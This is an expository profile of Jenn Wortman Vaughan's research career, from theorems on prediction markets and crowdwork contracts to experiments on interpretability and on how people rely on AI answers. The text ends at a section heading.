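# Jenn Wortman Vaughan's research from algorithmic economics to human-centered AI

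## Vaughan's career and her own account of the change

Jenn Wortman Vaughan is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in New York City. She studies how people understand and use AI systems, and how those systems affect them. She trained as a theorist, and in most of her early papers she proved theorems about machine learning, prediction markets or crowdwork. Prediction markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as the event's probability. Crowdwork consists of small paid tasks that many people do online through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Around 2014 she turned to experiments with people, and she later added interviews and other qualitative methods. She co-founded the Women in Machine Learning workshop, which first met in 2006, and in 2021 she was a program co-chair of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

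Vaughan came to theory partly by accident. After a bachelor's degree at Boston University in 2002, she went to Stanford for a master's, planning to work on computer graphics. A graphics professor turned her away when she asked about research, she recalled in Radical AI's *Designing for Intelligibility*, a podcast interview announced on 6 October 2020 (AIhub, *Radical AI podcast*, 2020). Friends then talked her into taking Yoav Shoham's class on algorithmic economics, the study of markets, auctions and incentives using computer science. She joined Shoham's research group. Stanford counted the subject as part of AI, so she changed her specialization and took machine learning courses too. Michael Kearns at the University of Pennsylvania was one of the few researchers then active in both fields, and she went there to work with him.

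According to her curriculum vitae (2024), Vaughan finished her doctorate in August 2009 with a dissertation called *Learning from Collective Preferences, Behavior, and Beliefs*, spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, and became an assistant professor at UCLA in September 2010. In October 2012 she moved to Microsoft's new laboratory in New York. The lab worked on machine learning, algorithmic economics and computational social science, and her research spanned all three. In a podcast that Microsoft Research released for the workshop's twentieth meeting in December 2025, she said the lab's economics group was already building prediction markets based on some of her theoretical results. She was speaking with Hanna Wallach, a co-founder of the workshop who joined the New York lab a year or two after her and became one of her closest collaborators.

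Vaughan is now a Senior Principal Research Manager in Microsoft's FATE group, whose initials stand for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. On her Microsoft profile Vaughan describes five themes:

- transparency and control
- appropriate reliance (accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong), together with human agency and critical thought
- the evaluation of generative AI from a human point of view
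- responsible AI in industry, meaning practical work on the fairness, transparency, safety and reliability of AI systems
- responsible research practices

### What a theorist means by a model

Papers in both fields Vaughan trained in open by defining a model, a list of assumptions about the world. In learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from data and how fast, the model usually covers where the data come from and what the learner may do. A common assumption is that every example is an independent draw from one fixed source. Theorists can then prove how the number of examples limits the error. For example, a textbook result called Hoeffding's inequality implies that 738 examples are enough to measure the error rate of a fixed prediction rule to within five percentage points with at least 95 percent probability, though this guarantee no longer holds if the source changes.

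In algorithmic economics, the model also describes agents, who are often people. Vaughan's example for Radical AI was a bidder in an auction who has a budget and well-defined preferences and beliefs, and acts to maximize expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by how likely the bidder thinks it is). Suppose the bidder values an item at $10 and believes a $6 bid wins half the time and an $8 bid wins 80% of the time. If winners pay what they bid, the $6 bid is worth $2 on average and the $8 bid $1.60. The bidder in the model therefore always chooses $6 over $8, and never gets tired or misreads the rules.

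Vaughan describes choosing the model as the artistic part of the work, and researchers differ in their taste. They all know that a model leaves out most of the world, but they hope to keep the few elements that matter and reason about their effects. Once the assumptions are stated, the rest follows mathematically, which is what drew her to theory. She had started her doctorate working on applied machine learning but left that area because it was "way too messy for me and too ad hoc". She told Wallach in the Microsoft Research podcast that theory had "none of the mess of the real world".

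A proof about bidders applies to a real auction only to the extent that real bidders resemble those in the model. Even so, Vaughan studied human behavior from early on. When she presented her dissertation work at New York University in April 2009, the synopsis in NYU's *Learning from Collective Preferences, Behavior, and Beliefs* (2009) described the internet as a new source of data about what huge numbers of people want, do and believe. A year earlier, in *Learning from Collective Behavior*, Kearns and Wortman had developed formal models and algorithms inspired by sociology and by large online experiments with human subjects. Vaughan also had some experience with experiments, having co-authored *Behavioral Experiments on Biased Voting in Networks* (2009), but her own account of how she changed direction does not include that paper.

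### The turning points as she tells them

The story Vaughan told Radical AI begins around 2014, when she had just written a paper on incentives for crowdsourcing. She described its model to Siddharth Suri, a colleague in the New York lab who designed behavioral experiments, many of them with crowdworkers. Suri immediately dismissed the model because it didn't match how real crowdworkers behave. Vaughan did not name the paper in the interview, but *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, which she wrote with Chien-Ju Ho and Aleksandrs Slivkins, came out in 2014 and fits the description.

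Vaughan kept pressing Suri on how to make the model more realistic. She had accepted that one of its assumptions about people was wrong and wanted a better one. The two ran experiments together on how crowdworkers respond to incentives, and she used the results to improve her model, so her experiments were still a way to develop theory.

The second episode changed what she wanted to find out. In about 2016, at a panel on AI and society in Washington, Vaughan heard a panelist say that AI systems would soon be good enough to remove all uncertainty from people's decisions. She was horrified. She argued that uncertainty is part of the world and of every machine learning model, and that telling people otherwise was irresponsible. Back in New York she complained to Wallach, and they spent the next couple of months working out why the remark bothered them so much. Wallach had her own reasons to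 care, because she was trained in Bayesian statistics, which requires researchers to state their assumptions and quantify their uncertainty.

Two things in the news added to the worry. Companies were talking about "democratizing" machine learning by giving model-building tools to people with no training in the field. Forecasters were also putting Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the US presidential election at around 80 percent, and much of the public treated the result as settled. Vaughan says she became "obsessed" with how well people understand models' predictions.

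The question led her and Wallach to a new literature on interpretable machine learning, which annoyed them. Researchers were proposing simple models or methods of explanation and calling them interpretable without defining the word or saying who was supposed to do the interpreting. They also rarely tested the models on people. A theorist would recognize the fault of offering a solution before stating the problem. With the Suri experiments in mind, Vaughan went to colleagues with backgrounds in psychology and other human-centered fields, and together they began testing such claims on people. She worked on the resulting study of interpretability with Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Jake Hofman, Dan Goldstein and Wallach, and in the Microsoft Research podcast she called it "kind of a gateway project".

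A project on fairness affected her similarly at about the same time. Kenneth Holstein, then a doctoral student in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers), came to the lab as an intern and interviewed industry practitioners about the problems they faced. Vaughan says that after that she could no longer reasonably ignore the messes of the real world, because responsible AI is in some ways "all about the messes".

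Her first fairness papers had been theoretical. She told Radical AI that when writing them she was comfortable using a mathematical model to show how a machine learning system could go wrong, but not to certify an algorithm as "provably fair". An overly stylized model of fairness can do real harm if someone acts on it. Her limit is sensible because a simplified case can be enough to show that a failure is possible, but a guarantee of fairness needs assumptions that hold wherever people deploy the system.

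In the 2025 conversation, Vaughan also recalls advice that Jennifer Chayes, a former director of the lab, gave her "many years ago". Chayes suggested that she identify which recent projects she had enjoyed working on and which she liked talking about afterwards, then look for the overlap. Many of the theory problems had been fun from day to day, like "little math puzzles", but at conferences she wanted to discuss problems about people instead. She estimates that most of her work is now closer to HCI than to machine learning.

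Both accounts are recollections, and they differ in emphasis. Suri has a large part in the 2020 account, while the 2025 account moves from the theory years to the panel and the two projects that followed. Wallach, who was there for much of it, remembers Vaughan's anger about the panel and describes the fairness project much as Vaughan does. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, a 2015 experimental paper by Ho, Slivkins, Suri and Vaughan, supports the account of the Suri episode.

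### What she says stayed the same, and what did not

Vaughan holds that her subject has not changed. She told Wallach that when she started her doctorate, she was already interested in people and AI systems together, "just like I am now". In her curriculum vitae, she also describes her whole career as a study of the interaction between people and AI systems, first in prediction markets and other crowdsourcing systems and then in responsible AI. This is a generous use of the term "AI system". A prediction market resembles a machine learning model in that it combines many people's beliefs into a forecast, but it is not an obvious example of one.

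She also credits her training as a theorist with a skepticism she kept after she moved away from proving theorems. Theorists must state every assumption, and in 2016 she was alarmed that people might use a model's predictions without knowing the assumptions or the uncertainty behind them. Theorists also learn to look for flaws in arguments. She told Radical AI that she starts doing this whenever she hears about an AI system, and that she would like to make other people equally skeptical.

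Vaughan's claim is only about interests and habits. She does not offer a formal theory that covers both a trader in a prediction market and a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system's output, and she does not present the interpretability experiments as tests of her earlier theorems.

Vaughan describes the people in her early work as "mathematically ideal people" and says she now studies real ones, with methods she had to learn from others. In 2020 she spoke of an identity crisis, saying, "I don't even know if I identify as a theorist anymore." Some people told her that she was no longer doing computer science, and one member of the field mocked her work on documenting datasets as not being research. She said she had won more prizes for standard theory but found the new work more important and more satisfying. In 2022 and 2023 she gave a talk subtitled "Why My Research Trajectory Took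 a Surprising Turn".

The change was also slower than an anecdote about a panel suggests. Vaughan's curriculum vitae lists papers on incentives in forecasting and wagering from 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, alongside the experiments and interview studies. In the *Bio* on her website, she places her "intellectual roots" in machine learning theory and algorithmic economics and says that she now often draws on methods from HCI and the social sciences.

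### Transparency and intelligibility

A theorist's insistence on definitions is easy to see in how Vaughan handles the vocabulary of her new field. Researchers use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely and often interchangeably, which she calls a constant source of frustration. She takes her own scheme from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body whose advice appeared in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Following the group, Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, a book chapter of 2021, divide transparency into three parts:

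- **Traceability.** The people who develop or deploy a system document their goals, definitions, design choices and assumptions. Vaughan thinks of this as being transparent with oneself and one's team. Her example is the datasheet, a document in which the creators of a dataset record why and how they made it.
- **Communication.** The same people are open about where they use machine learning and about its limits. Microsoft's transparency notes, which describe the characteristics and limitations of its products, do this for customers.
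- **Intelligibility.** The people with a stake in a system can understand and monitor its behavior as far as their own goals require.

The expert group calls intelligibility "explainability." Vaughan finds that word too narrow because an explanation is only one way to help someone understand a system, and a model simple enough to read may not need one. She has used "interpretability" in her own papers, but came to prefer "intelligibility" because a thing has to be intelligible *to someone*, and the word draws attention to that person. It also has a longer history in HCI, which Vaughan and Wallach trace to 2001.

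One case in their chapter illustrates the definition. In the 1990s, researchers were building models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model used rules that people could read, and the researchers noticed that it treated asthma as *lowering* the risk of death. It had learned this pattern because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received excellent treatment and tended to do well. The model was intelligible to those researchers for finding a bug. Someone refused a loan needs different information, perhaps what would have to change for the bank to approve it, which would be less useful to a data scientist looking for errors.

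Understanding a system can also lead people to trust it less. Vaughan and Wallach discuss a school system whose ratings showed one teacher's quality changing dramatically in a single year. The ratings were based only on students' test scores, and administrators who knew this could have given the ratings less weight. Vaughan, who calls herself a natural pessimist, wants intelligibility tools to highlight parts of the data or the model that need closer examination.

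She is wary of strict general rules because the right form of transparency depends on the people and the setting. Speaking for herself and not for Microsoft, she told Radical AI that standards might make sense in fields such as housing and lending, which governments already regulate heavily, but that most others would need flexibility. Full openness also has drawbacks, since it can help people game a system or expose a company's proprietary methods. A company might therefore reveal which kinds of information its model uses but keep the model's details private.

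She and Wallach hold researchers to a stricter standard, arguing that anyone who claims a system is intelligible should state a testable hypothesis about particular people and their goals, then test it with an experiment.

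## Proofs about ideal people in markets and paid online work

The guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality fails when the source of the examples changes, and in practice it often does. A company may train a spam filter on its current users' email and then give it to a new user who receives different email. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much accuracy such a filter can lose. Vaughan was one of the six authors. They call the current users' email the source domain and the new user's email the target domain, and they proved that, with high probability, every rule the learner might choose satisfies

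target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + sampling allowance + λ

- Source error is the share of the current users' email that the rule gets wrong.
- Divergence measures how different the two kinds of email look to the learner. Take two rules the learner is considering and compare how often they disagree on source email and on target email. Half the divergence is the largest gap that any pair of rules produces.
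- The sampling allowance is there because the learner estimates the divergence from a limited number of emails.
- λ is the error on the source plus the error on the target for the single rule that does best on both together. If the new user wants newsletters that everyone else marks as spam, λ is large, and more training on the old email will not help.

If the source error is 3%, half the divergence is 5 percentage points and λ is 4%, the filter gets at most 12% of the new user's email wrong, plus the sampling allowance. The learner can estimate the divergence without spam labels by testing how well a classifier can tell the two users' email apart. But λ depends on labels from the new user, so without them the learner has to assume that people mostly agree about spam. The sampling allowance can also be very large. With 10,000 unlabeled emails from each user, it is about 57 percentage points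 even for a simple rule that weighs nine features of an email. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what affects a filter's error than for estimating a particular filter's error rate.

People enter this theorem only through the labels they give. Vaughan's theorems about markets and paid work also depend on what people want.

### How an automated market maker sets prices

In a market with few traders, someone who wants to buy may find nobody selling. Many prediction markets therefore use a market maker, a program that always offers to trade. For each possible outcome, it sells a contract that pays $1 if that outcome happens and nothing otherwise, and it keeps a list q of how many of each contract it has sold. In a cost-function market, a single formula C(q) determines what traders pay. A purchase that changes q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q), and the current price of a contract is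 the rate at which C rises as traders buy more of that contract.

The best-known cost function is the logarithmic rule, which comes from the economist Robin Hanson:

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

Here pᵢ is the price of contract i, and the operator sets b to control how far each trade moves the prices. The prices are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities, and nobody can make a sure profit by buying one of each contract. In *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, Chen and Vaughan (2010) proved that a cost function C has these properties exactly when it is differentiable, never falls when traders buy more, and rises by k dollars when someone buys k shares of every contract.

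In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100, C starts at 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, and both prices start at 0.50. A trader then buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises to about 97.4, so the trader pays the difference, about $28.10, and the price of "yes" rises to about 0.62. If the event happens, the shares pay $50 and the trader makes about $21.90.

The operator can lose only a limited amount of money. Suppose traders buy a total of 500 "yes" shares and the event happens. They paid about $431.40 and receive $500, which leaves the operator $68.60 short. However many shares they buy, the shortfall never exceeds 100 ln 2, or about $69.30. With N outcomes the limit is b ln N. An operator can treat the loss as the price of the forecast. A larger b makes the market steadier but more expensive to run.

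The logarithmic rule also gives traders a reason to be honest. A trader who moves the price of the winning outcome from p to p′ makes a profit of b ln(p′/p). Traders who care only about expected profit and don't plan to trade again do best by setting the price to the probability they believe is right. A trader who is afraid of losing money would stop before reaching that price, and one who plans to trade again might mislead the others first.

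### Trades as training data

Machine learning researchers had been studying a problem that looks quite different. In each round, an algorithm gives N experts weights that add up to 1. Each expert then receives a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average of these losses. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any expert. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an adversary picks the losses.

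Trusting the expert who has done best so far doesn't achieve this. Chen and Vaughan give an example with two experts whose losses start at ½ and 0 and then alternate between 0 and 1, so that the current leader always has a loss of 1 in the next round. After 100 rounds the algorithm has lost 99, while each expert has lost about 50. A good algorithm has to change its weights more gradually.

Chen and Vaughan showed that a market maker can do this job. The argument runs as follows:

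1. Match each expert with an outcome in an imaginary market. The market's prices are never negative and add up to 1, so the algorithm can use them as weights.
2. After each round, pretend that traders sell the market maker some shares of each expert's contract, in proportion to that expert's loss. The number of shares is ε times the loss, where ε is a small number. Experts with large losses see their prices fall.
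3. Add up what the market maker pays for these shares. It pays roughly the price times the number of shares, which comes to ε times the algorithm's own loss in that round.
4. Ask what the shares are worth at the end. If outcome i happens, the market maker collects ε times expert i's total loss. Its worst case is the outcome that belongs to the best expert, because it holds the fewest of those shares. It is then out of pocket by about ε times the algorithm's regret.
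5. Use the limit on the market maker's losses. If it can never lose more than B, the regret cannot be much more than B/ε.

The third step is only approximate because prices move during a trade. With a correction for this, the regret after T rounds is at most B/ε + εφT/2, where φ measures how quickly prices respond to trades. The best choice of ε makes this bound √(2BφT), which grows more slowly than T, so the average regret goes to zero.

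For the logarithmic rule, B is b ln N and φ is 2/b, so b cancels and the limit becomes 2√(T ln N). With two experts and 10,000 rounds, total regret is at most 167, or less than 0.02 per round. The weights are those of Weighted Majority, a standard learning algorithm that researchers had developed without markets in mind. A 2008 paper that Vaughan co-wrote had derived the market maker's maximum loss from the regret bound for Weighted Majority, and the 2010 paper derived the regret bound from the maximum loss.

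Chen and Vaughan proved that the match extends beyond the logarithmic rule to every market with a convex cost function. Each such market corresponds to a Follow the Regularized Leader algorithm, which gives more weight to the experts with the best records but adds a penalty, the regularizer, to keep the weights stable. Choosing a cost function amounts to choosing the penalty. For example, a market based on a quadratic scoring rule corresponds to online gradient descent, another standard algorithm.

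In this sense a market maker learns from trades as an algorithm learns from data. Chen and Vaughan suggest that this hints at why prediction markets forecast well. It is only a hint, because the theorem holds for any sequence of trades, including foolish ones, and so doesn't show whether the traders know anything.

In *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization* (2013), Jacob Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan generalized the framework to cover markets with fewer contracts than outcomes. Ten horses can finish a race in 3,628,800 orders, too many for a contract each, but a market could sell contracts such as "horse A finishes ahead of horse B". They characterized the cost functions that limit the operator's loss and rule out sure profits for traders in such markets. In economics, Melo's *Learning in Random Utility Models Via Online Decision Problems* (2022) extended the results of both papers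 to a standard family of models in which people's choices are partly random.

### Paying workers whose effort nobody sees

Vaughan's work on crowdsourcing also uses regret, but the people in it have more to decide. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, conference paper 2014, extended journal version 2016) considers a requester who posts the same kind of task many times. Before each worker arrives, the requester posts a contract that sets a payment for each level of quality. The worker decides whether to take the task and how hard to work.

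Workers in the model aim only to maximize their expected pay minus the cost of their effort in time, energy and missed opportunities. The requester sees the quality of the finished work but not the effort behind it, and even careful workers sometimes make mistakes. The requester also doesn't know what kinds of workers there are. Each worker is drawn independently from a fixed population.

Suppose careful work costs one worker 20 cents of effort and produces a good result 80% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and always produces a poor result. Careful work earns a bonus for good results only 80% of the time, so this worker will be careful only if the bonus is at least 25 cents. A worker whose effort costs 40 cents needs a bonus of 50 cents. A higher bonus therefore buys more good work but makes each piece more expensive, and the best level depends on how many workers of each kind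 there are. In this simple case, the most profitable contract pays nothing for poor work. Workers in the model still accept it because careless work costs them nothing.

The requester can learn about a contract only by offering it. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. With two levels of quality and payments in whole cents up to $1, the requester has 5,151 contracts to choose from, even after excluding those that pay more for worse work. A coarse grid of contracts may leave out the best one, but a fine grid takes too long to test.

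Ho and his co-authors designed AgnosticZooming, an algorithm that refines the grid only where doing so seems worthwhile. It represents each contract as a point in a square, with one coordinate for the pay for poor work and the other for the extra pay for good work. It starts with the whole square as a single region. In each round, it picks the region with the highest optimistic estimate of profit and offers either that region's lowest-paying contract or its highest-paying one, at random.

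Those two contracts limit all the others in the region. In the model, raising the extra payments never lowers the average quality of the work or the average amount paid. A contract in between can therefore bring in no more value than the highest-paying one and cost no less than the lowest-paying one. Once the algorithm has enough data that the range within these limits matters more than chance variation, it splits the region into four. It seldom returns to regions that look unprofitable, so those regions stay large.

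The guarantee limits regret, the gap between the requester's profit and what the best contract in a chosen set would have earned if offered every time. When the population of workers meets a technical condition, regret in the two-effort example grows no faster than about T^0.6, where T is the number of workers. A search over a fixed, evenly spaced grid cannot guarantee better than T^0.75. For 10,000 workers, these come to about 250 and 1,000, although the theorem leaves out constants that could change the comparison. In simulations with 5,000 workers, AgnosticZooming matched or beat the fixed grid at every spacing tested. According to the paper, a fixed grid could do about as well if the requester knew the number of workers in advance and could tune the spacing to it. The simulated workers all behaved as the model assumes, so the simulations tested the algorithm but not the model's assumptions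 about people.

Ho and colleagues knew that real workers often behave differently. They used their assumptions about behavior to prove only one lemma, and they pointed out that it needs only a weaker assumption about the crowd as a whole, that raising the extra payment for some level of quality makes work at that level or better more likely. Individual workers need not be rational. Ho and colleagues later added that their results also hold under the revised model of workers from their experiments with Suri. If this was the paper whose worker model Suri dismissed, his objection weakened its description of workers more than its theorem.

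The proof still cannot show that a real crowd has this property, or that its behavior stays fixed while the algorithm learns. The paper cites an experiment in which the first payment workers saw affected what they were willing to work for later, so a requester who keeps changing the pay might also change the behavior the algorithm is meant to learn. The guarantee concerns the requester's profit. The paper shows how to add a minimum payment but does not examine what contract would be best for workers.

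### How a price can miss the truth

Even traders who behave exactly as a model requires can produce a wrong forecast. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, including Vaughan, 2017) splits the gap between a market price and the true probability into three parts. The traders in its model dislike risk, have noisy beliefs about the truth, and take turns at random to make whichever trade suits them best.

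Sampling error is the gap between the truth and the price the traders would settle on if they traded only with one another. It comes from the noise in their beliefs. If their mistakes are independent and cancel out on average, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of traders N grows.

Market-maker bias comes from having an automated market maker at all. Under the logarithmic rule, the market maker affects the final price as if it were an extra trader who thinks every outcome is equally likely, and a larger b puts more money behind that belief. Suppose ten equally cautious traders all believe an event has an 80% chance. With the risk aversion used in the paper's simulations, the formulas put the final price below 0.80, at 0.78 if b is 1 and 0.67 if b is 10.

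Convergence error is the error that remains because trading hasn't finished. A small b keeps the bias low, but it also lets each trade move the price a long way, so the market needs more trades to settle. In the simulations, a larger b gave better forecasts when there were few trades, and a smaller one did better as trading went on. Vaughan and her coauthors also found that an operator who wants to hold the bias steady should set b in proportion to the total cash traders are willing to spend.

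They compared the logarithmic rule with a set of separate markets, one for each outcome, whose prices need not add up to 1. For the same accuracy, neither design needed more than about twice as many trades as the other, so forcing prices to add up to 1 helped less than they had expected. But the model assumes that each trader's own beliefs are consistent, and the researchers cite experimental evidence that the logarithmic rule may have a larger advantage when they are not.

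The reassuring result about sampling error depends on traders making independent mistakes. If all the traders have read the same misleading poll, adding more of them will not correct the price. Dudík and colleagues do not analyze biased or correlated beliefs, and an operator could not learn from any theorem how common such beliefs are in a particular market.

### Fairness and the later theory

Vaughan's theoretical work on fairness used models to expose failures, not to certify algorithms as fair. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies people who change their behavior to get a better result from an algorithm, as applicants do when they pay for test preparation. In the model, two groups face different costs for doing this. A decision-maker following the best policy then wrongly accepts some members of the lower-cost group and wrongly rejects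 some members of the other. Subsidizing the higher-cost group can even leave both groups worse off. Whether a particular college's subsidy would do harm depends on what its applicants actually spend and how they respond.

In 2024 Vaughan, Rupert Freeman, Jens Witkowski and David Pennock published a proof that two apparently separate problems are equivalent: dividing goods fairly among people who value them differently, and running a wagering mechanism, in which people stake money on their forecasts and split the pot according to accuracy. The article replaced a 2019 conference paper, just as a 2023 article on forecasting competitions replaced a paper from 2018. In a 2020 paper with Freeman, Pennock and Chara Podimata, Vaughan returned to learning from expert advice, this time with experts who might misstate their beliefs to gain influence over the algorithm.

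## Experiments on pay, explanations and reliance

Vaughan helped run experiments on people while she was a doctoral student. For *Behavioral Experiments on Biased Voting in Networks* (2009), she and her co-authors linked 36 people in a virtual network and asked them to agree on one of two options. Each person could see only their neighbors' current choices. If all 36 agreed within a minute, everyone earned money, with some earning more for one option and some for the other. Otherwise, nobody earned anything. The researchers ran 81 of these games. In some networks a well-connected minority consistently got its way, and groups did better when people knew that others had opposing incentives. All the results come from the same 36 people, who may have learned from game to game.

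The crowdwork experiments with Suri tested the effects of payment. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) compared Mechanical Turk workers who could earn a bonus for good work with workers who could not. Bonuses raised quality on some tasks and made no difference on others. The researchers concluded that bonuses work only when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people who try harder do it better. Proofreaders catch more errors when they slow down, for example, but extra effort won't help someone translate a language they can't read. The bonus also had to be big enough for workers to notice, but the exact standard for earning it mattered little.

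In the experiments, many workers believed that a requester might reject poor work and pay nothing for it, so even a fixed payment depended partly on performance. The standard model of workers omits this belief, so the revised model adds each worker's beliefs about the chance of being paid. Take the worker from the earlier contract example, whose careful work takes effort worth 20 cents and succeeds 80% of the time, and whose careless work always fails. In the standard model, no fixed payment makes this worker careful. Now suppose the worker expects the requester to pay for all good work but reject half of the poor work. A fixed payment of 60 cents is then worth 54 cents on average with care and 30 cents without. The 24-cent difference exceeds the 20 cents of effort, so the worker is careful even without a bonus. Ho and colleagues showed that the new model fits their findings, but they had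 built it to explain those findings, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

### Guessing apartment prices with a model's help

Many machine learning researchers assumed that people would use a model better if it had few inputs and they could see how it worked. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. The final version appeared in 2021 at CHI, a leading HCI conference.

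In the first experiment, 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers in the US estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. Each received a flat $2.50. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers randomly gave people a model that used either two or all eight of these facts, with its workings either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two-input model was

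price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For the main comparisons, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference between the groups came from how the screen presented the model.

People practiced on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured three things:

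- **Simulation:** how close people came when guessing the model's prediction.
- **Following:** how close their own estimates were to the model's prediction on ten ordinary apartments.
- **Correcting mistakes:** how far they moved away from the model on two apartments that it priced much too high.

The apartments that the model overpriced had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom.

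People who saw the simple model's workings were best at simulating it, but there was no statistically significant evidence that they followed it more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model followed theirs. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The other overpriced apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. Seeing a model's workings made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price for that apartment. Having a model improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments, but copying its predictions would have improved them more.

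The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and with prices cut to a tenth, which brought them closer to prices in the rest of the country. The results were much the same. In both experiments, people who saw all the workings of the eight-input model did worst at simulating it and at estimating ordinary prices. The researchers had not predicted this and found it only in a later analysis of the data.

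In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the model. Someone who goes from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has moved half the distance. The simple visible model, the complex hidden one and predictions that the researchers attributed to a human expert all had similar influence. This time, seeing the model's workings did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had already noticed the odd apartments when making their first estimates.

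The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people, using only the two-input model. Half of them saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings were again worse at correcting it, but with the message there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had overloaded people, who then overlooked the unusual layout. The result fits this explanation, but the message would also help people who had missed the layout for other reasons.

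The experiments covered one type of model, one housing market and people with no special training. Participants with the two-input model could also see six facts it did not use, which may have made them trust it less. Seeing the model's workings did help the researchers themselves, who noticed its large weight on bathrooms and designed the overpriced apartments around it. In separate work, Vaughan studied how data scientists use interpretability tools.

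A simpler way to help people judge a model is to tell them how often it is right. Ming Yin, Vaughan and Wallach tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), measuring how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Q. Vera Liao, who often writes papers with Vaughan, reports in the 2025 slides *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* that the stated accuracy affected how much people relied on the model, but that the effect weakened once they had seen how well it actually did.

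### Hedges, explanations and sources

A language model's answers can also include words that signal doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and three co-authors gave 404 people medical questions. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine with no hedge, a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but my guess is") or an impersonal hedge ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like"). First-person hedges led people to agree with fewer wrong answers and made them more accurate overall. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim also reports in the talk *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that hedging made people more cautious.

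Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on a system's answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". But hedging improves decisions only if the system hedges more often when it is wrong. If it hedged on everything, people would reject correct answers too.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study of 16 people using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the person ended up agreeing with it. Participants said that explanations, links to sources and contradictions in ChatGPT's responses influenced them.

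The researchers then tested these features on 308 American adults recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, with three links, with both or with neither. An explanation here means an argument for the answer, which need not reflect how a language model reached it. People agreed with Theta this often:

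| What Theta gave | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. Participants also didn't answer on their own first, so the percentages include some people who already held the same mistaken belief as Theta, and therefore overstate reliance. The comparison between kinds of answer is still fair because the researchers assigned them at random.

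Whether a designer should add explanations to sources depends on how accurate the system is. With Theta right half the time, people got 52.6% of answers right with sources alone and 51.5% with both sources and explanations. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%, so explanations would be worth including.

People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sources, because the researchers did not assign contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred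 naturally in the explanations for three of the twelve questions, and those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

The result for sources is also limited because the links were all real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from AI systems, and because 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of answers right, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so some of the gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

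### Reliance as an economic choice

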